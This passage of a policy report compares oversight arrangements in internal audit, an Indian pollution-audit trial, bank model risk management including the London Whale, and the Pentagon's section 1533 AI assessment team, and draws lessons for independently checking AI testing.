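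American rules have focused on whether an internal audit department exists and whom it answers to. The New York Stock Exchange has required its listed companies to have one since 2006. In 2013 NASDAQ proposed a similar rule that would have made the audit committee solely responsible for the department. Ege argued that the proposal should address competence too, but NASDAQ shelved it after companies raised concerns about costs and benefits. He also noted that American regulators did not enforce internal audit quality outside banking.

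### A job on the way to management

Even with a strong board and unlimited access, an auditor can still hope for a job in the unit under audit. Most Fortune 500 companies regularly move internal auditors into operational management, according to a 2009 IIA report cited in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015). The practice gives future managers a wide view of the company, but it also gives auditors a reason to please the people they may soon work for.

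Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairmen about how rotating internal auditors into management affects financial reporting, then tested their ideas on company data. Companies that rotated auditors this way had lower-quality financial reporting than those that did not. The safeguards that reduced the difference were consistent leadership or supervision within the audit department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction from management.

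Sometimes the head of internal audit rotates too. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* described finance staff who take the top audit job for a while after working under the chief financial officer, to whom they may later return. The IIA advised that the audit committee should help choose and appraise the person, and should look especially hard at how the department audits the area he or she came from.

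Rotation has a benefit that doesn't appear in the audit department's own record. Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Management's Internal Audit Experience on Earnings Management*, found that companies whose managers had once worked in internal audit did less "real" earnings management, which means changing business decisions, such as delaying useful spending, to reach a profit target. The effect was strongest where those managers had more power or held financial jobs. The effect also held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, and when they counted only audit experience from a previous employer, which makes the company's own audit department a less likely explanation.

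An AI company that moves engineers between testing and product teams would face the same tradeoff. The testers might go easier on a team they hope to join, but the product team would gain people who know what a good test looks like. The safeguards are a small burden in comparison. For example, a company could bar testers from reviewing a team that is recruiting them.

### When a plant chooses its own auditor

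None of these researchers could decide which companies got independent auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) came much closer by running a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors were outside firms, not plant employees, so the trial is only indirect evidence about internal audit.

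Since 1996, Gujarat had required environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. An audit team visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

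Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

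| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who rechecked the readings | In practice, almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which revisited a random 20 per cent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely readings matched the rechecks |

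Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the plants.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. The rechecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, as if auditors had picked numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. In the rechecks, 19 per cent of readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

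The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Auditors probably still fabricated some readings, since they reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. They reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

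About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions themselves and found that plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

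The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator was most likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, and in over 70 per cent when a plant was more than ten times over. In the compliance condition, honest audits raised p for every plant, but L was high only for the worst offenders. Better auditing would probably have done little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

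The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central pay, rechecks and bonuses, because the sample was too small to test each alone. The researchers also doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no rechecks could simply keep the extra money, and one that faced rechecks but still needed plants to hire it would want a reputation for leniency. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began in the second year, which is some evidence of the bonus's effect, but that comparison was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

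The reform therefore combined independence with checks on the auditors. The IIA's standards require an external assessment of each audit department's quality, but this is a much looser check than repeating one in five measurements.

The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

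### Auditing AI tests

An AI unit that tests its own product and reports the results is like a Gujarat plant that chooses its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues quote a former Indian environment minister describing the same problem in planning: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

A board or an oversight team could copy two parts of the trial without a reorganisation. It could have a separate team rerun a random fifth of the tests that units report, which would take little work for automated tests. It could also compare what each unit spends on testing with what the required tests should cost. A unit that spends half that amount has probably skipped some of the testing, as the auditors in Gujarat had.

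Rerunning a test is a good check on the tester only if two honest testers would get similar answers. In Gujarat, the auditors and colleges used the same standard methods at the same outlets, usually within two weeks of each other. Tests of an AI system can give different results if someone rewords the questions, and the system may have changed since the first test. A bonus for matching the recheck would then partly reward luck. It could also discourage a tester from trying a new method that finds a real problem.

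Financial auditors' criteria give them a similar advantage. Accounting rules are detailed and long established, so an auditor who finds a misstatement can usually point to the rule it breaks. AI teams often have only the kind of abstract guidance that Deng and colleagues described. Without a specific rule to cite, an auditor who tells a product team that its chatbot is "insufficiently safe" is offering an opinion, and the product team may be better informed.

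Auditors don't need to settle that argument to check whether a unit ran the tests it said it would, whether it did so before launch and whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards. At Homeland Security, such an audit would have caught the late testing of Mobile Fortify, but it would not have shown whether the testing was any good. Judging that requires people who understand the systems, and Abbott and colleagues' results suggest that an independent audit department without them would achieve little. How well internal audit would work at AI companies therefore depends partly on whether audit departments can hire engineers whom product teams also want.

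## Can risk officers restrain a bank's profitable business lines?

A bank's risk officers have to restrain its traders while the trades are still making money. This is closer to what an AI oversight team does before a launch than internal auditing is, since auditors usually examine decisions after they are made. A trader can collect bonuses on a risky position for years before it loses money, and the bank bears most of the loss when it does. Risk officers cap the size of such positions and check the models that measure them. But they and the traders work for the same chief executive, who also wants the profits.

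Banks have two advantages over most AI companies. They have spent decades learning to express risk in numbers, so a risk officer can point to a limit that a desk has breached. Government supervisors also inspect banks.

### When a desk breaks its limit

A hypothetical trading desk has a $20 million limit on its *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose in a day. In this example, the desk should lose less than its VaR on 95 days out of 100. Procedures differ between banks, but they usually handle a breach of the limit roughly as follows.

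Overnight, the bank's computers revalue the desk's positions and calculate a VaR of $24 million. In the morning an alert goes to the trader, the head of the desk and the desk's risk officer. The risk officer first rules out a mistake, such as a trade entered twice, and then finds out why VaR rose. The desk may have bought more, or markets may have become more volatile while the desk did nothing.

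If the breach is real, the desk can sell or hedge enough to get back under $20 million by a deadline, or it can ask for a waiver, such as a limit of $25 million for two weeks, which someone senior to the desk has to approve. If the desk neither gets back under the limit nor gets a waiver, the risk officer escalates the breach, and the chief risk officer or chief executive can order a forced reduction.

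Waivers are sometimes justified, because selling quickly in a falling market can cost more than the risk it removes. But a desk can also make that argument when it isn't true, and it knows its market better than the risk officer does. Since the computers catch nearly every breach, p in the compliance condition is close to 1. The outcome then depends mostly on q, which here is the chance that senior managers refuse the waiver.

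The desk can end the breach less conspicuously by changing the model. If its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, its VaR is 1.645 times their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of $14.6 million gives a VaR of $24 million. If the bank adopts a new model that puts the standard deviation at $9 million, VaR falls to $14.8 million and the breach ends without the desk selling anything. The desk could then enlarge every position by 35 per cent before reaching its limit again.

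### Effective challenge

A limit therefore restrains a desk only if someone independent checks the model behind it. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7, became the standard American guide to such checks. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the supervisors defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get the model changed. In their view, challengers need incentives, which are stronger if they are separate from the model's developers and the bank's pay practices support them. They also need the competence to find faults, and influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

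In the compliance condition, competence raises the chance of finding a shortfall (d), incentives raise the chance of reporting it (r), and influence is q. A bank that ignores its validators therefore can't compensate by hiring more competent ones.

The supervisors expected most validation to come from staff who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the verdict. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it. Validation had three parts:

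- Validators assess whether the model's design and assumptions make sense.
- They monitor whether the bank is using the model as intended, and whether markets or products have changed.
- They compare the model's predictions with what happened. A desk should lose more than its 95 per cent VaR on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year, so if it does so on 30 days, the model is probably too optimistic.

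The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) considers whether a model's users can challenge it. Users know the business and have a strong interest in models that work. But they are less likely to question a result that favours them, and may think a model is sound because its results look good. For example, a trader will complain about a value-at-risk model that is too strict but has little reason to complain if it is too lenient.

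SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank supervisor, replaced it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents they rescinded. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but loosens much of what surrounded it:

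| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should challenge | Objective, informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to do it | Objective experts with enough independence, and the standing to bring about change |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
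| If a bank ignores it | Supervisors referred to their "expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new size threshold is a large change for smaller banks, because the FDIC (2024) had expected the old guidance to apply to banks with as little as $1 billion in assets. The promise not to criticise banks may matter less, because it follows the agencies' existing rules on the status of guidance, and supervisors can still act if poor model management is unsafe or breaks the law.

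The 2026 guidance also states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". This fits the evidence that formal reporting lines are a poor guide to internal auditors' influence. But a bank could cite this passage to justify leaving validators inside the business line that profits from the model. Another passage accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it, as long as the bank adds other controls.

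The supervisors' detailed advice on checking models does not cover generative and agentic AI, the kind of system that AI companies now build. The supervisors excluded these models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their own risk practices instead.

### The London Whale

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase changed a VaR model much as the invented desk did. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the most complete official account of what followed.

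The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

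The portfolio breached all five kinds of risk limit that the office had. Between January and April 2012 the bank recorded more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels. In January the portfolio pushed the entire bank's VaR over its limit for four days in a row. The alert went up the hierarchy as it should, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. The office was about to adopt a new model that it expected to lower the VaR figure.

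The new model took effect on 30 January and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. A specialist in the office had built it, and it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in partly by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model under pressure from the office to finish quickly. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the published figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

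A reviewer applying the 2011 guidance could have objected on all three counts. The developer worked for the unit that would benefit, the reviewers missed an arithmetic error, and they lacked the influence to insist on more time.

Other measures still showed warning signs. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose from a very small change in the cost of insuring against default. The portfolio exceeded it by 100 per cent in January, 270 per cent in early February and more than 1,000 per cent by mid-April. Staff in the office kept trading while they argued, perhaps rightly, that the measure suited the portfolio badly because it treated quite different contracts alike. Another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk officer in the office dismissed its results as "garbage".

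Even Bruno Iksil, the trader known as the Whale, wrote to his superior in late January that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". The traders kept buying until 23 March, when Ina Drew, who ran the office, ordered them to stop. Her order was the first effective restraint, and it came from the head of the unit rather than a risk officer. By then the positions were so large that the office could not sell them without driving down their price.

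Risk staff in the office received plenty of alerts, but nobody would make sure that positions were sold in response. The traders also hid part of the losses by valuing their positions too favourably. Senior managers raised limits, disputed the measures and waited for a better model, each of which can be reasonable on a given day. A rule that capped the number of waivers a desk could have in a quarter, or barred a change of model while the desk was in breach, would have made the pattern easier to see.

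### Do risk officers make banks safer?

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost the money. One bank's loss can't show whether such arrangements help, so researchers have compared many banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together the 72 held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers gave each company a score for the strength and independence of its risk management. The score combines six features, weighted by a statistical method that looks for what they have in common:

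| Feature | How common it was, across all companies and years |
| --- | --- |
| The company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% |
| That officer is an executive of the company | 40.2% |
| That officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% on average |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
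| The risk committee meets more often than average | 43.9% |

The pay figures are partly estimates because companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. The researchers assumed that a risk officer outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth.

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured danger by *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Tail risk was about 10.6 per cent lower for a company whose score was one standard deviation higher, though they warned against relying on the exact size of the crisis results.

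The link also held from 1995 to 2010. Within the same company over time, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 13.2 per cent lower tail risk the following year. That is equivalent to a fall of about 4.1 per cent, rather than 4.7 per cent, on the average bad day.

Banks with stronger risk officers might take fewer risks simply because cautious banks do both, and some evidence supports this. Companies that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen them more than others did. Comparing each company with itself over time rules out a fixed culture of caution as the explanation, but not a change in attitude. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in attitude could not explain the whole link.

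*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, is far less encouraging. It examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to an account by the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. Banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately traded options, but not of futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

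Pernell and colleagues attribute this to changes in the officers' profession. Risk managers had gained power in the crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few executives feared insolvency. They responded by offering to maximize profit for a given level of risk, which meant leaving a smaller safety margin below the permitted limits. In Pernell's words, they reasoned that "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders" (quoted in Newswise, 2017). After laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required better risk controls, chief executives promoted these risk managers to show compliance. Pernell also suggests that other managers became less careful once a senior officer seemed to have risk under control.

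### Do the two findings conflict?

Both studies cover American banks over the same years but measure different outcomes. A bank can hold many derivatives and still lose little if the contracts offset its other risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant relationship between a company's pre-crisis score and how many derivatives it held for trading during the crisis, so their safer banks were not simply the ones that avoided derivatives.

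Both studies link risk oversight to greater derivatives activity. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at companies with larger derivatives trading operations, and they take this as a sign that riskier banks invest in stronger controls. Pernell and colleagues think instead that risk officers lead banks to use more derivatives. Both could be true, since a bank planning to expand its trading might appoint a chief risk officer first, and the officer might then encourage the expansion.

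A company's score rises when its chief risk officer becomes an executive, whereas Pernell and colleagues see such promotions as part of the problem.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses a change in the law to get closer to cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, the study compares companies that already complied with those that the law forced to change. It also compares companies just above each threshold with companies just below it.

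Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk. Risk fell substantially after the law, but the new committees and officers do not seem to have been the reason. The result applies mainly to banks near the thresholds, and other parts of the law might have hidden a small effect.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their result as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because they tested whether a post existed, not how strong it was. The two studies also defined a chief risk officer differently. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer with company-wide duties as one, so every company in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, and after that companies could differ only in the other features.

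Two further studies suggest that a risk officer's influence matters more than the title. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research that found lower default rates at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study in which banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Neither study could rule out that careful companies simply treat their risk officers better.

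None of this research measured what the risk officers were trying to achieve, although Pernell's explanation depends on it. A high q doesn't show their aims, because a well-paid officer with the chief executive's support can either hold traders to a strict limit or persuade the board that the limit is too strict. Federal Chief AI Officers, who must also promote the use of AI, have a similar choice.

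Canada might help to separate the effect of risk officers' power from the effect of their goals. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before 2008 but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell does not know whether Canadian risk officers had different goals or whether chief executives and investors watched them more closely.

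## Can the Pentagon's AI assessment team hold the military services to one standard?

Like a bank's risk officers, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) has two goals that can conflict. The CDAO is supposed to spread AI through the armed forces, but since December 2025 the law has also given the CDAO a team that must decide how the department assesses AI. The military services and combatant commands that will have to use the team's standards have their own budgets and AI staff and do not answer to the CDAO.

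The military services already use a lot of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026, counted 378 reported uses as of February. One is Maven, which detects and identifies objects in images and video. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through a version of Maven from the software company Palantir during Operation Epic Fury. The team will be writing standards for systems that commanders already depend on.

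### What section 1533 requires

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team under section 911, headed by the CDAO (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, but its stated purpose also includes the "rapid development or procurement" of those models.

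The department's Chief Information Officer, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the official in charge of buying weapons for each military department all have representatives on the team. So do the AI chief and the information chief of every military department, every combatant command and the Joint Staff. With three military departments and eleven combatant commands, that comes to about 35 people, compared with 13 on the spectrum team.

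This gives every major component a hand in writing the standard, which should help the team avoid requirements that make no sense in the field. It also lets a service argue for a standard it already meets. The team has six duties:

- Develop a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses now.
- Write department-wide guidelines for evaluating models it may use later.
- Design governance structures for developing, testing and deploying models.
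- Decide how thorough an assessment should be, given the risks of the model's final use.
- Create ways for components to work together on testing and deployment.
- Design a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI.

The last duty comes closest to creating an approval gate, but the team only designs the process, and the law does not specify who gives the approval.

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how a model was developed. It must address the department's ethical principles for AI and set time periods for validating models, which matters because suppliers replace them often. It must also let the department rely on assessments that other federal agencies have already done.

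The Secretary must also choose "functional leads", organisations that lead on AI applications in particular areas. The CDAO leads on business systems. For the other areas, such as intelligence or logistics, the Secretary must consider each candidate's expertise, its ability to set assessment standards and its "equities", meaning its stake in the area. An organisation with a stake in an area knows the work, but it may also be the main user of the systems it sets standards for. Bank supervisors wanted most validation to be done by people with no stake in the result.

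### Which systems count as "major"?

The Secretary must assess every "major" AI system. To count as major, a system has to meet three conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that federal security rules class as high-impact, or one whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or departmental functions such as personnel management.

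Systems still in research or testing do not count. The second condition is based on the number of users, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. A tool that 40 analysts use to recommend targets would not need the compulsory assessment, while a writing assistant with 5,000 users on a sensitive network could. A component could also stay under 500 users by limiting accounts or by labelling two versions of a tool as separate systems, and the experience of Homeland Security's agencies shows that labels can matter a great deal.

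The law sets these dates:

| Date | What must happen by then |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary names the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary picks a successor to the team and plans the handover |
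| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

Congress will receive yearly reports on the successor's work for three years. Permanent offices also took over from earlier section 911 teams, but this time Congress planned the handover from the start.

The schedule is tightest in the seven months between finishing the framework and finishing the assessments. Nobody has published the number of major systems. If there were 100, the department would have to complete more than three assessments a week. It could start early by testing a draft framework, but assessors in a hurry will probably rely on whatever evidence the components already have.

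### What the law leaves out

ARI, an advocacy group that supported section 1533, calls the section's requirements "mandatory" in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The Secretary does have to assess the major systems, but the law sets no penalty for a component that ignores the framework and does not require anyone to withdraw a system that fails its assessment.

The text does not give the AI team its own budget, the same problem the spectrum team had. The AI team also has no veto unless the Secretary delegates one to it under section 911.

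The team also has no right to see the components' test results. The Pentagon's weapons-testing director has legal access to every record in the department. The AI team will see only what components choose to submit, unless the Secretary orders them to share more. That would leave much of the real authority, which Aghion and Tirole define as effective control over decisions, with the services.

The law also doesn't settle who carries out the assessments. It gives the job to the Secretary, who could delegate it to the team, the functional leads or the components that own the systems. If components assess their own systems, someone else would need to rerun a sample of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

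Congress will receive a briefing within 30 days after the department completes each of the first four steps in the table. If the department misses a deadline, the committees will get no briefing under this clause until the step is complete. GAO, by contrast, reported on section 911 about every six months, whether or not the Pentagon had finished anything.

One change made during drafting may help the team. The Senate committee's bill made the department's AI head responsible for establishing a cross-functional team (Maher, *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*, July 2025). The final law gives that duty to the Secretary, who can give orders to every service.

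### Has the Pentagon set up the team?

It is unclear whether the Secretary met the 1 June 2026 deadline. There seems to have been no prominent announcement of the team by early December, and no public draft of its framework. This is only weak evidence that the team does not exist, because the law requires a briefing to congressional committees but not a public notice. Still, a delay would not be surprising, since the Secretary signed the spectrum team's founding memorandum nearly three months late.

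Congress could use the defence act for fiscal 2027 to change the team's position, but it apparently had not passed the act by November 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with one that only a Senate committee had approved. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number.

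The drafts would give the CDAO more to do. A House subcommittee's May 2026 text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the CDAO set up a "rapid deployment framework" for AI on the department's shared platforms. It would also cover security, authorisation and governance, so it could overlap with the framework that section 1533 requires. One member's amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the CDAO lead preparations for artificial general intelligence as well.

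Another part of the subcommittee's text would create a stronger power than any in section 1533. Components would have to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to one official, and the department could not punish people for reporting in good faith. For the most serious reports, the official would have to require a corrective action plan and confirmation that the fixes were in place before anyone continued using the system. This requirement could stop the use of a system, but only after someone had reported a problem. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants incident reports collected centrally, as part of a law on autonomous weapons and AI.

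### How the CDAO's office has done so far

The new team will depend on an office that has struggled with a similar job. The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and in May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set out six basic tenets for applying them. A 2022 plan, known as the Pathway, divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". GAO describes a federated arrangement in which the CDAO provides guidance and policy, while components do the work and find the staff and money for it.

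GAO found that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the department published the Pathway. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the CDAO's office, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while restructuring the office.

The components' main forum for this work is the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities at the time, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting its responsibilities or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

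Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that officials from four Pentagon components had run into problems that they thought working together would have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was building its own governance system, found it hard to learn what other components were doing.

The components wanted more help than the central office gave them, and the council stopped because its organisers were busy, so none of these complaints shows a service resisting oversight. Earlier cross-functional teams stalled similarly when nobody had set aside money or staff for them.

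GAO also surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* lists many of the answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
| --- | --- |
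| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four said that their system had none |

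At least two of the nine components that had or planned an oversight body had taken no steps to assign it any work. Such a body would satisfy a checklist without raising p in the compliance condition.

GAO cautions that the survey cannot represent the whole department. It covered ten uses, less than 3 per cent of the 378 the department had reported, and officials thought the real total was higher. The answers also came from the components themselves. The survey took place while the council was not meeting and before Congress passed section 1533, so it can serve as a baseline for judging the team's work but can't show any effect of that work.

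Some components described obstacles that enforcement would not remove. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models. Section 1533 requires the framework to cover how developers documented their models, but a service can't supply documents that its contractor keeps secret. A bipartisan Senate bill might help, because it would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

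The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. Its record on earlier advice is mixed. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, planned to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. GAO still counted its AI workforce advice as unfinished in May 2026, and has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry it out. GAO was satisfied, however, with the CDAO's response to an earlier recommendation to set up a yearly review of whether the department's AI strategy needed updating.

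### A lower reporting level and a faster strategy

The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

Suppose the Navy wants to deploy a system that has failed the team's tests, and the CDAO objects. Before the move, the CDAO's boss had authority over both sides. Now the CDAO has to persuade the under secretary, who does not command the Navy, to take the dispute higher. The under secretary may need the Navy's cooperation on other projects and prefer to let this one go. The move could also help the team by giving it closer contact with the engineers and test facilities that a good assessment needs.

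Section 911 offers a way around the problem, because it requires a team's leader to report directly to the Secretary. The CDAO would then report to the Secretary as head of the team and to a different boss as head of an office. Going to the Secretary would mean bypassing that boss, who also has a representative on the team. If Katz and Allen are right that people attend to whoever seems to control their careers, the CDAO will not do this often.

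The Secretary's priorities may matter more. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the "Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon. GAO reports that the strategy called for an "AI first" force in every component, with new timelines for developing AI. Lawfare quotes it as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board to target whatever slows the department down, and directed the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

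The strategy also changed the department's definition of Responsible AI, which now includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. This rule governs what suppliers may forbid and does not help anyone find out whether a model works.

GAO notes that adversaries are investing heavily in military AI, and delaying a good defensive tool can cost lives just as fielding a faulty one can. So a Secretary who thinks the department tests too much may sometimes be right. But a service that has skipped an assessment can now quote the Secretary in its defense, which lowers q, the chance that senior leaders back the overseer.

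The board cannot repeal section 1533, because Congress wrote it into law, but it may not need to. The law requires a framework and an assessment but lets the department decide how hard the tests are and what happens after a bad result.

### The case that one standard is faster

The Pentagon responds to this conflict by arguing that good assessment speeds adoption. According to the 2022 Pathway, people hesitate to use AI they do not trust, so evidence that a system is reliable gets it into use sooner. Section 1533's provision for reusing other agencies' assessments rests on a similar idea.

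In a hypothetical case, five components want to use the same commercial model, and each would need six weeks to assess it, or 30 weeks of work in total. If one component did a full assessment that the others accepted, and each of the other four spent a week checking the model in its own setting, the total would fall to ten weeks.

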